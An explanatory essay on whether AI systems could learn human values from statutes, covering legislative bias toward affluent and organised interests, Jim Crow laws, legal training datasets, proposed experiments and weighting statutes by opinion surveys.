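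Enforcement records would help to identify dead laws. Wlezien, in *On Policy Responsiveness*, separates what governments decide from what they carry out and what happens as a result, and statutes record only the first. But a low number of prosecutions is hard to interpret by itself. Prosecutors may rarely use a law because the public no longer cares about it, because they lack the money to enforce it, or because almost everyone obeys it. American prosecutors hardly ever charge anyone with treason, for example, but few people would conclude that the public has come to tolerate it.

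## What a model trained on statutes would learn

Even if every law came with a date and an enforcement record, a value learner would still have to infer whose preferences produced it. Legislatures combine the wishes of many people, some of whom have more influence than others. A learner that misjudges that influence will attribute one group's wishes to everyone.

### Whose wishes the law adds up

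Suppose one person in ten is affluent, and a legislature is deciding how much to spend on buses. The affluent want to spend $100 a year per resident, and everyone else wants $300, so the average preference is $280. But the legislature gives the affluent half the total weight and settles on $200. A value learner that assumes equal weights would estimate the average preference at $200, which is $80 too low.

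If the learner already knew what the affluent wanted and gave everyone equal weight, it would estimate from a $200 law that everyone else wants about $211. That is $89 less than those nine people in ten actually want, so the learner would greatly underestimate the gap between the two groups.

The size of the mistake depends on the weight the legislature gives the affluent (*w*), their share of the population (*s*), and what the affluent (*A*) and everyone else (*B*) want:

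Error = (*w* − *s*) × (*A* − *B*)

Here that is (0.5 − 0.1) × (100 − 300), or −$80. The error disappears if the groups want the same thing. In Gilens's data they usually wanted similar things, so a learner could look accurate on most subjects and still fail on those where preferences differ by income.

More statutes would not solve the problem. If the affluent want $100, the $200 law fits any of these combinations:

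| Weight on the affluent | What everyone else wants |
|---|---|
| 10% | $211 |
| 50% | $300 |
| 80% | $600 |

Each additional statute gives the model another number, but it also adds an unknown, namely what everyone else wants on that subject.

### Why behaviour is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They consider a system that watches a person and tries to infer what the person wants. Behaviour depends on those wants and also on how the person turns them into actions, including every bias and mistake along the way. Armstrong and Mindermann call this second part the planner:

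*p*(*R*) = *π*

Here *R* is what the person wants, and *p* is the planner that turns *R* into the behaviour *π*. The system observes only *π*. Even if it knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, it can't rule out any *R*, because there is a planner that produces *π* whatever the person wants.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce the explanation. Three absurd explanations are among the simplest: the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way, the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do, or the person is perfectly irrational and wants the opposite. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart that is about equally simple, in which both the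 person's wants and the way they act on them are reversed.

They argue, without proving it, that a realistic account of a person is much more complicated than any of these. For example, people will pay more for something after seeing an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include such details.

In a legislature, *R* is what the public wants, and the planner is everything between the public and the statute book, including elections, committees, vetoes and lobbyists. If Congress doesn't require background checks for private gun sales, it may be following public opinion or ignoring it. The theorem concerns a single agent, but its one-line proof also applies to a legislature.

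A developer who labels every statute as publicly approved has adopted the "perfectly rational" explanation, in which legislatures enact only what people want. This explanation is simple, but its perfect fit to the statutes is no evidence that it is true, because it would fit a dictator's decrees equally well.

People do infer what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must therefore share what they call normative assumptions, which don't come from observation alone. Developers need such assumptions too, even when they use surveys, because answering a pollster is also behaviour. But the assumption that people mostly tell pollsters what they want is easier to defend than the assumption that legislatures mostly enact what people want. If developers accept the first assumption, they can use surveys and referendums to learn how the planner turns preferences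 into statutes, and so in which direction statutes are likely to depart from what people want.

### Missing laws and repeated ones

Statute books don't record popular bills that failed. How much harm this does depends on the training method. A model trained to imitate statutes would get no text on the subject from them, so its output would depend on its other training data. A reward model needs examples of both acceptable and unacceptable conduct, and the obvious source of acceptable examples is whatever the law allows. In a state that doesn't require background checks for private gun sales, selling a gun to a stranger without one would be labelled acceptable, although large majorities in surveys favour checks. Such errors favour existing arrangements and the people who benefit from them.

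Some gaps in the statutes exist because legislatures aren't allowed to fill them. The First Amendment prevents American legislatures from banning most insults and many lies, however much people dislike them. A model trained only on statutes can't distinguish these gaps from those left by public indifference or a blocked bill.

Laws that do pass can count too many times. The asbestos act that twelve states copied from one organisation would appear in the training data twelve times, and each copy would push the model in the same direction. This repetition favours groups with the staff and money to promote a bill in many states.

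Developers routinely remove duplicates from training data, but the usual method could miss copied sections of law. *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) reviews the filters behind five well-known training datasets. For four of them, developers used MinHash, which estimates how much two documents overlap. The paper's own legal dataset stores the American state codes in 217 files that average nearly six million words each, so one copied section would not make two files look alike. For the fifth dataset, developers compared passages of three sentences. That method would find the copies, but it would also discard the repetition when fifty states had adopted the same rule because people everywhere wanted it.

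### North Carolina's Jim Crow laws

Legislatures revise only a small part of the law each year, so statutes also carry forward the preferences of earlier electorates. This can badly mislead a model trained on them, as North Carolina's Jim Crow laws show. Jim Crow laws enforced racial segregation and white supremacy in the American South. In 1951 the lawyer and activist Pauli Murray published a collection of race laws from across the United States, but there were too many Jim Crow laws for one person to find them all. On the Books, a project at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, set out to find the ones in North Carolina using machine learning.

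The team converted scans of every law the state passed from 1866 to 1967 into text and split the text into sections. Experts labelled a sample of sections as Jim Crow or not. According to On the Books' *Project Overview*, the sample included laws that Murray and the legal scholar Richard Paschal had already identified. The team trained a model on these labels and ran it on the remaining sections, and a lawyer checked every section it flagged.

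On the Books' *Project Outcomes* counts 1,939 Jim Crow laws. About 19 per cent of the laws the model flagged were false alarms, often because they used the word "white" in a sense unrelated to race. On the Books' *The Laws in Context* counts over 900, out of more than 297,000 items of legislation from the period. On either count, Jim Crow laws make up less than 1 per cent of the legislation.

A developer could not safely train on the rest after deleting that 1 per cent, because the model could find only laws with explicit racial language. Legislators wrote some laws, especially on voting, to discriminate without mentioning race, because federal law protected civil rights. The team had to consider the legislators' intent, which the text often conceals.

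Deleting every discriminatory law would still leave a larger problem, because the remaining laws also leave out the preferences of people who were denied the vote. Black people made up about a third of North Carolina's population in 1900, and the state was taking away their votes. In the bus example, this would give a third of the residents a weight of zero. A school budget from 1910 may contain no offensive language, but it still reflects what white voters' representatives agreed among themselves. On the Books points out that race in some way affected every law of the period.

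Training a model only on the current code would exclude most of these laws, because they are no longer in force. But a developer who wants to use dates and repeal histories to learn how opinion changed has to include them. Henderson and colleagues faced a similar choice with old court opinions and kept them, partly because to interpret civil rights cases, a model needs information about the injustices behind them. That is a good reason if the model only has to learn the law. A model meant to learn values would also have to treat a law's repeal as evidence against that law.

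Old statutes are also hard to scan accurately. The scanning software read about 84 per cent of words correctly and often misread numbers, especially 3s and 8s, so ages, fines and dates in such a corpus are unreliable. *On the Books* (Henley, Bruckner and colleagues, 2023) reports that the project is expanding to two more states, where the labelled examples may be useful because states often borrow laws from one another.

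### What legal datasets contain

Developers who want a model to learn from law may reach for an existing legal dataset, and most of the text in it may not be legislation. Pile of Law has about 256 gigabytes of text from 35 sources:

| Source | Gigabytes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US court opinions and filings from the CourtListener archive | 149 | 58% |
| Two collections of contracts | 56 | 22% |
| Decisions on veterans' benefits | 18 | 7% |
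| State codes | 9 | 4% |
| US Code (federal statutes) | 0.4 | 0.1% |
| Everything else | 24 | 9% |

In this dataset, posts from two legal advice forums on Reddit take up more space than the whole US Code. A model trained on it would learn mainly from people in disputes and from contracts that companies' lawyers wrote. Nay's argument that legislators answer to voters applies to federal and state statutes, which are less than 4 per cent of the text.

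A corpus of statutes alone would still give some subjects far more space than others. Henderson and colleagues don't break the statutes down by subject, but the parts of the US Code on taxation and on health and welfare are among the longest, while the ban on murder takes up a few lines. A model is also trained on many other texts about murder, so this imbalance wouldn't teach it that tax matters more. The imbalance matters more if a developer turns each provision into a label, because most labels would then concern technical rules that the public has never thought about and that organised interests watch closely. Kim and colleagues found that tax bills attracted the largest share of lobbyists' support, so a corpus heavy in tax law would magnify the lobbyists' influence.

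A developer could take the same number of provisions from each subject, but would then have to decide what the subjects are and whether gun control deserves as many labels as fisheries.

### Minimum standards

In most places, the law requires parents to feed and house their children and have them educated. Few people would call someone who did only that a good parent. Much of the law sets minimum standards like these and leaves people to decide how to live above them. A value learner that treats whatever is lawful as good will have standards that are too low, because it will have learned what people refuse to tolerate but not what they admire.

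Statutes can also make a learner too strict. Kolt and colleagues point out that lawmakers wrote most laws expecting only partial enforcement. A legislature may set a speed limit of 55 miles an hour knowing that most drivers will go 60 and that the police will not stop them. People also accept that someone may have to speed in a medical emergency. A value learner would conclude from the statute that the public disapproves of driving at 57.

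Penalties are an unreliable measure of disapproval for a similar reason. If the police catch one litterer in a hundred, a $500 fine costs litterers an average of $5 per offense. The legislature may have chosen a large fine because litterers are hard to catch rather than because people think littering is a serious wrong.

### People without a vote

Critics of learning values from law object that statutes leave out or wrong people who can't vote. Roughly one American in five is too young to vote, and American laws also affect foreigners abroad and people not yet born. The interests of all these people influence legislation only as far as voters and legislators choose to consider them.

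Laws often protect those who cannot vote. Voters care about their own children, and legislatures have banned child labour and protected endangered species. But voters' concern tends to weaken for people who live far away or are not yet born. If a law moves pollution across a border, or leaves a debt for people living in 2150, the people harmed cannot vote against it. The legislature might pass it unanimously, and a model trained on the statute would learn it as a consensus, because nothing in the text would show that those people had no say.

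Defenders of statutes can reply that the alternatives also leave people out. Most surveys exclude children, no survey can reach future generations, and the people who rate a model's answers are adults. Surveys and raters therefore wouldn't solve the problem, but that doesn't show that statutes record the values of everyone they affect.

Kolt and colleagues ask what an AI should do about tax laws that mainly harm a minority with too little power to change them. They raise the possibility of aligning AI systems with the human rights in international law. This could protect people whom a legislature ignores. But governments negotiate treaties, and voters usually have less influence over them than over statutes, so a developer who relied on treaties would give up part of the democratic case for using law.

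Statutes from one country can also misrepresent people in another. Henderson and colleagues compared how courts in several countries treat criminal records. US federal courts almost never remove a criminal case from the public record. Germany automatically seals nearly all criminal records after a set time, and its courts have fined people for publicising sealed ones. The Pile of Law dataset is mostly American, partly because the main archive of British and Irish judgments forbids copying. An AI trained on it and used in Germany would tend to value public access over a former offender's privacy more than German law does.

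A law that harms a minority with the majority's support is a different problem. Such a law may accurately record what most people wanted, so measuring public opinion better would not solve the problem.

### What tests on models have found

Researchers have mostly tested models trained on general text, and the political positions in that text predict the model's own well. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled training documents from three families of open models. They used other language models to classify each document's general political leaning and its stance on eight issues, such as migration and social welfare. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.7 to 6.3.

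For each issue, Ceron and colleagues subtracted the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and divided the result by the total of both. Thirty documents in favour and ten against would score 0.5. They then asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting advice websites, such as one proposing free childcare. Each statement had 72 versions, and each model answered every version 30 times. The models' positions had a correlation of 0.88 with those in the data. Most models already showed this pattern before developers trained them to follow instructions.

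A correlation across eight issues can't prove that the documents caused the models' views. The public might hold many of the same positions, so the models could be matching public opinion as well as their data.

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' answers with public opinion and with training data. It used 32 US Supreme Court cases, and researchers had surveyed at least 1,500 people on each. In one, the court ruled that states could not ban religious gatherings during the pandemic, and 54 per cent of respondents agreed, including 77 per cent of Republicans and 29 per cent of Democrats. Xu and colleagues put the same questions to eight models and searched five large training datasets for documents on each case. The models' answers strongly reflected the leanings of the training data but did not correlate strongly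 with public opinion.

This is the closest published test of what a value learner would absorb, but it has limits. Only two of the eight models had trained on the exact dataset the researchers searched. A language model judged the documents' positions, and its scores correlated at 0.68 with human judgments on a sample of 80. The study also concerned court rulings, and its documents were general text rather than statutes.

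If the result extends to statutes, a model trained on them would absorb the positions in the law, and nothing in its training would move it towards public opinion where the two differ. But the result may not extend to statutes, because people on the internet argue for their positions, while a statute usually just states a rule.

Researchers can study what causes a model's views by training an existing model further on chosen text and seeing what changes. Xu and colleagues cite two groups that have done this to study political bias. Henderson and colleagues trained a model from scratch on Pile of Law, but they tested its performance on legal tasks, not its views.

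Any further training would start from a model that already differs from the public. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with a representative sample of Americans on 116 short moral scenarios. Most models put more weight on care and fairness, relative to loyalty, authority and sanctity, than the public does. Within each company's range, the larger and more capable models were further from the public. Greater capability alone therefore can't be relied on to correct the errors in statutes.

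Research on social bias in legal text has focused on courts. *Analyzing Bias in Swiss Federal Supreme Court Judgments* (2025) looks for bias in a dataset for training models to predict rulings, using a list of more than 600 terms for social groups. It warns that such terms alone don't make a model biased. The false alarms over the word "white" in North Carolina illustrate the same difficulty. The paper also cites earlier research on gender and racial bias in word embeddings, which represent each word as numbers based on the words that appear near it.

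*Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026) tests behaviour instead of vocabulary. It gives leading models a realistic Czech divorce case and examines whether their views on how the parents should share care of the children show gender bias. The same test would suit a model trained on family law. But with a general model, researchers can't tell whether a bias comes from statutes, judges or the internet.

### The experiment nobody has run

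No one appears to have trained a model on statutes and then checked whether its values moved towards the public's or only towards the law's. Kolt and colleagues say that researchers still need to study how the legal text already in training data affects AI systems. The experiment shouldn't be expensive, because the state codes in Pile of Law total about 1.3 billion words, a modest amount of further training for a small open model.

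Researchers could make several versions of the same model for each state:

| Further training | What the comparison would isolate |
|---|---|
| None | The model's starting point |
| The state's code | The effect of its statutes |
| The same amount of text from contracts and court filings | The effect of legal language alone |
| The code with selected rules reversed | Whether the content of the rules matters |
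| Labels of approval and disapproval based on the code | Whether labels change values more than imitation does |

The test questions should cover policies on which state law and majority opinion often disagree, because a model that had learned either one would give the same answers wherever they agree. Lax and Phillips's 39 state policies would be a good start. For each policy, researchers would ask the model what the state's law is, what most residents want and what the law should be. A model could learn the statutes well enough to answer the first question correctly without changing its other answers. Researchers should also ask about everyday situations that no statute covers, because a model meant to learn values is supposed to generalise to them.

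They could then estimate how far the model's answers about what the law should be had moved:

Change in answer = *a* + *b* × law + *c* × opinion

The baseline for measuring the change is the version with no further training, because the model's earlier training will already have included text about many of these laws and polls. If *b* is large and *c* is close to zero, the model has adopted the state's laws, including the ones that most residents oppose. If *c* is clearly positive, the model has learned something about residents' wishes from the code as a whole that the law on that subject does not reflect.

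Surveys only estimate what people want, so a second experiment could use an invented country where the researchers decide what people want. They would set the preferences of the affluent and of everyone else on several hundred subjects, give the affluent half the total weight, and generate the resulting statutes. After training a model on these statutes, they would tell it what the affluent want and ask what everyone else wants. On bus spending, an answer near $211 would mean the model had assumed equal weight for each person, and an answer near $300 would mean it had somehow found the true weights. The researchers could then delete some popular laws, or copy a lobby's bill into twelve invented states, and measure how far each change moved the answers.

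## Weighting statutes by opinion surveys

If developers can't tell from statutes alone whose wishes they record, they could also use opinion surveys. *Survey weighting* gives a statute more influence in training when surveys show more public support for it. No developer appears to have tried this, though most of what it requires already exists.

Nay ranks one of those parts, the polls, below legislation because they aren't available at the local level, cover only mainstream issues, and give results that depend heavily on wording and sampling. Statisticians can now estimate local opinion fairly well from national surveys, but they have no comparable remedy for subjects that pollsters ignore or questions whose answers change with the wording.

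### From a survey answer to a training weight

A developer would start by matching each statute to a survey question about the same policy. From the answers, the developer would estimate the probability *p* that a majority supports the policy, and turn it into a weight:

Weight = 2*p* − 1

A law that certainly has majority support gets a weight of 1. A law with an even chance of majority support gets a weight of zero and drops out of the training data. A negative weight swaps labels of approval and disapproval, which can introduce errors. For example, most people might oppose a ban on using a phone while driving only because they think the fine is too high, not because they approve of drivers using phones. A cautious developer would set negative weights to zero.

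Suppose 54 per cent of 1,000 randomly chosen people support a law. The standard error, which measures how far a random sample typically strays from the true figure, is √(0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. Support is about 2.5 standard errors above 50 per cent, so the probability that a majority supports the law is about 0.99. Now suppose the pollster describes the same law in different words and support drops to 44 per cent. The probability of majority support falls to less than one in 10,000. A change in wording alone has made the developer nearly certain that the public opposes a law it had seemed nearly certain to support.

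If reasonable changes in wording typically move the result by about 5 points in either direction, the total error is √(1.6² + 5²), or about 5.2 points. The probability for the first poll then drops from 0.99 to 0.78, and interviewing 100,000 people instead of 1,000 would raise it only to 0.79.

Surveys also have more sampling error than the simple formula implies, because pollsters count some respondents more heavily than others to make the sample resemble the population. The Pew Research Center (2026) reports a margin of error of 3.8 points for a group of 1,017 older women, while the formula gives 3.1. Pew also warns that question wording and practical difficulties can add error.

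The developer can combine a survey with the fact that the law passed. If passage is independent evidence, the likelihood ratio of 1.65 from Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki's figures raises a 0.78 probability of public approval to 0.85. Without a survey, passage raises an even chance to 0.62, and if a survey already gives 0.99, passage adds almost nothing. So the better the survey, the less the developer needs the statute as evidence of approval. The statute would still supply details that don't fit in a survey question, such as who is exempt from a rule and what happens in an emergency.

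### Estimating opinion in every state

To weight state laws, a developer needs to know what each state's residents think. A national survey of 1,000 people would include about two from Wyoming. Lax and Phillips handled this problem with *multilevel regression and poststratification* (MRP), which combines national surveys with census counts to estimate opinion in small areas or groups.

The researcher first gathers national surveys that asked the question and recorded each respondent's state, age, education and so on. The next step is a regression, an equation that predicts each person's answer from those facts:

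logit(probability of support) = constant + age effect + education effect + state effect

The logit transformation keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1. Real models include more characteristics, usually at least sex and race.

The regression is "multilevel" because it also predicts the state effects, from facts such as how each state voted for president. A state's own respondents move its estimate away from that prediction, and they move it further if there are more of them. For example, a state's characteristics might predict 50 per cent support for a law when 14 of its 20 respondents, or 70 per cent, are in favour. If states typically differ from their predictions by 5 points, the best estimate is about 53 per cent. With 280 of 400 respondents in favour, it would be 66 per cent. (This leaves out the logit and the respondents' other characteristics to keep the arithmetic simple.)

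The equation then gives the predicted support for every type of person in the state. In the final step, poststratification, the researcher averages these predictions according to how many people of each type the census counted there:

| Type of resident | Share of the state's adults | Predicted support | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, no degree | 35% | 60% | 21.0 |
| Under 50, degree | 15% | 70% | 10.5 |
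| 50 or over, no degree | 35% | 40% | 14.0 |
| 50 or over, degree | 15% | 55% | 8.3 |
| Whole state | 100% | | 54% |

If graduates were more willing to answer surveys and made up half of the respondents in each age group, a plain average would give 56 per cent. Poststratification corrects this. It can also weight each income group by its share of the population, regardless of the group's influence on the legislature.

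MRP answers most of Nay's objection about local coverage, at least where good census data exist. *Bounding MrP* (2026) addresses how to estimate local opinion without detailed census data. *Multivariate MRP* (2025) extends the method to several questions at once, because even very large surveys have too few respondents in each state to show which combinations of policies people support. This extension would help estimate support for packages such as the 2017 tax act.

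The method works less well when a state's opinion is unusual. Age, education and presidential votes probably don't predict well whether Alaskans want hunters to land planes and shoot wolves. If a survey had few Alaskan respondents, MRP would estimate Alaskans' views largely from those of similar people elsewhere. MRP also works only if a pollster has asked the question, and any distortion in the wording affects every state's estimate.

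### Laws that no survey covers

The US Code has tens of thousands of sections. About half of Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki's 103 proposals and about a third of Gilens's 1,779 passed, which gives roughly 640 measures with polls. If the code had 40,000 sections and each measure matched a different one, the surveys would cover 1.6 per cent of it. A large act can affect hundreds of sections, so a question about one may cover more than a single section, but respondents judge only the act's general idea. Many of Gilens's proposals, such as military interventions, would not have added anything to the code.

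The developer has to decide how to treat sections that no poll covers. Leaving them out would reduce the corpus to a few hundred subjects that pollsters happened to choose. Giving each one the weight that its passage justifies, 2 × 0.62 − 1 or 0.24, would keep the corpus but barely correct it. If 20 provisions in a corpus of 1,000 had polls that gave them a weight close to 1, the other 980 would still carry 92 per cent of the total weight. The developer could instead apply an act's measured support to all of its sections, but that would count a clause that a lobbyist slipped into a popular act as popular.

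The obvious answer is to run new surveys, but they would have to be enormous. Getting 1,000 answers on each of 40,000 sections would take a million interviews if each respondent answered 40 questions. Most respondents would never have heard of most of the provisions before.

Surveys would also share one of the biases in legislation that they are supposed to correct, because pollsters mostly ask about subjects that politicians and journalists are already discussing. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in 1960 that deciding what politics is about is the greatest power in politics, and people with money and organisation have more of that power than others. If they keep a subject out of Congress, there will be no statute on it and probably no poll either.

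### Opinions people don't really have

People often answer survey questions about subjects they have never considered. The political scientist Philip Converse studied a group of Americans interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, about 65 per cent took the same side two years later, compared with the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses. One would expect this result if 30 per cent had fixed views and the rest answered at random (0.30 + 0.70 ÷ 2 = 0.65). Converse called the random answers non-attitudes.

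Respondents who have no real view and answer at random pull survey results towards 50 per cent. If 70 per cent of respondents do this and the survey finds 54 per cent support, then support among the other 30 per cent is about 63 per cent. The developer would have to decide whether majority support within that smaller group counts as public approval, or whether the law should get no weight.

Converse may have been too pessimistic. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that much of the instability in people's answers came from vague questions, and in 2008 Ansolabehere and two colleagues found that people's views look far more stable when researchers average answers to many questions on the same subject. This suggests that a developer can learn from surveys roughly how much regulation of guns or pollution people want, but much less about what they think of a particular clause.

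Question wording can also bias answers in one direction, and averaging many answers to the same question won't remove that bias. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, fewer than a quarter of respondents asked about "welfare" in the mid-1980s said the government spent too little on it, compared with more than 60 per cent of those asked about "assistance to the poor". A benefits statute could therefore get a very high or very low weight depending on which phrase the developer used. Neither phrase is simply wrong, because "welfare" may remind people of programmes they dislike and "the poor" of people they want to help, and most benefits laws involve both. A developer who asked several versions of the question would at least see that the answer is unstable, and could then lower the statute's weight.

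Opinions can change even more when people have time to learn about a subject. In a deliberative poll, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of people answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, spends a day or more discussing it and questioning experts, and then answers the survey again. Texas electricity companies held eight such polls from 1996 to 1998. The share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent. By the end, participants know more than the people they represent, so their answers show what the public might think after similar preparation. A developer would have to choose between current and considered opinion, and could afford to measure considered opinion on only a handful of laws.

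Some opinions also change without much deliberation. Many of the teams that OpenAI funded to experiment with democratic input to AI found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. A single survey might therefore record a passing mood, and a law's weight would depend on when the survey took place.

### Simulated respondents

A developer could try to fill the gaps with language models that answer survey questions as if they were members of the public. This would cost very little, and a model could answer questions about all 40,000 sections without the fatigue that human respondents would feel.

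How well a model predicts survey answers depends on how the developer asks. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on 84 policy questions from a large national survey. They asked the model either to play one member of a demographic group, 20 times, or to predict the percentages for the whole group. Direct prediction got closer to the group's average answer in 73 per cent of comparisons. The simulated individuals agreed with each other far more than real people do. Developers can also train a model on past surveys. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports that this markedly improved predictions, including on topics that weren't in the training data.

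Many tests of LLM-simulated respondents use surveys whose results the model may already have seen. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, ruled this out by registering their predictions before the survey took place. They used GPT-4.1 to simulate each of 1,271 people who had answered a Baltimore survey in 2025, giving it the person's profile and answers to 258 questions. The model then answered 22 questions that were new in 2026. It predicted fairly well how the questions would rank by average answer, with a correlation of 0.71. The typical error was 6 per cent of the answer scale, but the error exceeded 10 per cent on eight questions. The model predicted that 64 per cent of residents had opened a window in the past day; the actual figure was 37.5 per cent.

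A good ranking would help a developer separate very popular laws from very unpopular ones. It would help less with laws that have support near 50 per cent, where an error of a few points can make the minority view look like the majority view.

Other tests are less encouraging. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with a simple lookup table of how people with the same demographics usually answer. On questions about American social attitudes, the models at best matched the table. On questions about values in 63 countries, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. They also exaggerated the differences between groups. For example, political leaning explains about 1.5 per cent of the variation in how much real Americans trust banks, but up to 67 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. Larger models did no better than smaller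 ones.

Smith's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Smith's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that they also made some answers look nearly universal. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) introduces a method that makes simulated publics more realistic by giving members of the same party stable differences, but concludes that simulated publics are still no substitute for a survey.

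The polling firm Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in the result, found that simulations did best on questions pollsters ask often. In its *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or more obscure questions. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the overall error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* cites an earlier simulation that came within four points on common political questions, but whose errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest.

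If the average error is 6.7 points and the errors follow a bell curve, a simulated result of 54 per cent support implies a probability of about 0.68 that a majority supports the law, barely higher than the 0.62 from knowing only that the law passed. A simulated result of 80 per cent would still be strong evidence of majority support. But most statutes without polls are obscure, and simulations seem to be least reliable on obscure questions.

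The weighting can also become circular if the developer uses the same language model to simulate the public and to learn from the weighted statutes. The model's estimates of public opinion come from its training text, which includes the laws and what lobbyists and journalists wrote about them, so the weights will mostly repeat what the model had already learned.

### Asking the public directly

AI companies have tried using public opinion to train their models, but they asked people how AI should behave and didn't ask about statutes. In 2023 Anthropic asked a roughly representative sample of 1,000 American adults to help write principles for a chatbot, and trained a model on the result. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) found that this model showed less bias than a comparison model on nine social dimensions, and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness.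 On contentious topics, the model tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing to answer.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger international survey. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to every prompt. An AI model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political speech, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals for change, postponed others and rejected the rest.

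The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, so the model's agreement with participants could be partly due to that training rather than the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges this, and also that participants had to read English and never saw the final proposals. The company chose the prompts and decided which changes to accept, so it kept much of the discretion that learning from statutes is supposed to remove.

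Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published *CoVal*, a follow-up based on the same data, in January 2026. It contains about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 prompts. Participants rated criteria from −10 to 10 and wrote many of them. Some criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants wanted the answer to include relevant Islamic context but leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it.

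Hitzig and colleagues then turned the criteria into scores and tested them on new answers with 982 people, most of whom had taken part before. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores matched the group's combined ranking about 75 per cent of the time. Average opinions are evidently easier to predict than individual ones. A shorter list of criteria did equally well, and it often reflected the dominant views among participants.

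*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues at Duke University, 2026) proposes building an AI's principles from people's general expectations of AI as well as their preferences while using it. All these projects avoid having to infer approval from a law, because they ask people about the conduct the developer wants to shape. But they cover only a few hundred or a few thousand situations, and no legislature has debated the results. A developer with a budget for surveys will often do better to spend it on questions about an AI's behaviour than on questions about statutes.

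### What weighting would do to each bias

Where good surveys exist, weighting should reduce some of the biases a model would learn from statutes. It would have little effect on others and could make a few worse.

| Bias in the statutes | Likely effect of weighting |
|---|---|
| Unpopular laws on prominent subjects | Reduces it |
| Laws that favour the affluent | Reduces it where surveys count all incomes equally |
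| Old laws that have lost support | Reduces it if the surveys are recent |
| State laws more partisan than residents want | Reduces it, with MRP |
| Obscure clauses written for organised interests | Mostly leaves it, because nobody polls them |
| Popular bills that never passed | Leaves it |
| Laws copied across many states | Leaves it unless the developer also discounts copies |
| Minimum standards mistaken for good conduct | Leaves it |
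| No voice for children, foreigners or future people | Leaves it |
| Too much attention to disputed national issues | Worsens it |
| Weak protection for unpopular minorities | May worsen it |

Weighting statutes by public support has real benefits. The 2008 rescue of Wall Street would lose most of its influence, as would a ban on adultery that residents no longer wanted prosecutors to enforce. But weighting changes only how much a statute counts, not its content. If a survey asked whether people support having a minimum wage, the law would get a high weight, and the value learner would become more confident in a figure about $2 below what residents want. To correct the figure, the developer would have to ask people what the wage should be and replace the number in the statute with their answer.

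Weighting can't restore missing laws either, because they aren't in the corpus. A developer could add failed bills and weight those too. On Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki's list, this would nearly double the number of popular measures, from 35 to 69. But the corpus would no longer contain only enacted law. The additions would come from surveys and legislators' drafts, and they would lack the endorsement that made Nay prefer legislation to polls.

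Pollsters ask most about subjects that divide the parties, so a developer who trusted only laws with polling data would give abortion, guns and immigration far more influence than food safety or contract law. Weighting subjects equally would help, but within each subject, the clauses that lobbyists care about most would usually still lack surveys.

An accurate survey could remove the influence of a law that protects an unpopular minority. If 45 per cent of people support a ban on discrimination against some group, the formula gives the ban a weight close to −1, or zero if the developer rules out negative weights.

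## Whether correcting law by majority opinion is justified

Under survey weighting, a ban on discrimination that 45 per cent of people support would lose its influence even if the survey were perfectly accurate. Whether that is a fault in the method depends on why statutes seemed worth learning from in the first place. The argument for correcting them has three steps:

1. Law deserves authority over an AI's values because it expresses the public's will.
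2. Gaps between statutes and surveys show where it fails to do so.
3. Developers should therefore repair those gaps.

### Where law gets its authority

Many political theorists would reject the first step. People in a large society disagree, so every law disappoints some of them. On procedural accounts, law gets its authority from how people make it, and those who lose a fair contest still have reason to accept the result.

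Scudder and Grillos draw on the best-known account of this kind, by the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In this view, citizens should be able to see themselves as the law's authors as well as the people it binds. Habermas wrote that social power should pass through the "sluices" of public communication before it becomes government action. At this stage, people have to give reasons for what they want and answer those who object, and some change their minds. A majority's first preference may be changed or dropped as a result. A government that enacted poll results directly would skip this stage.

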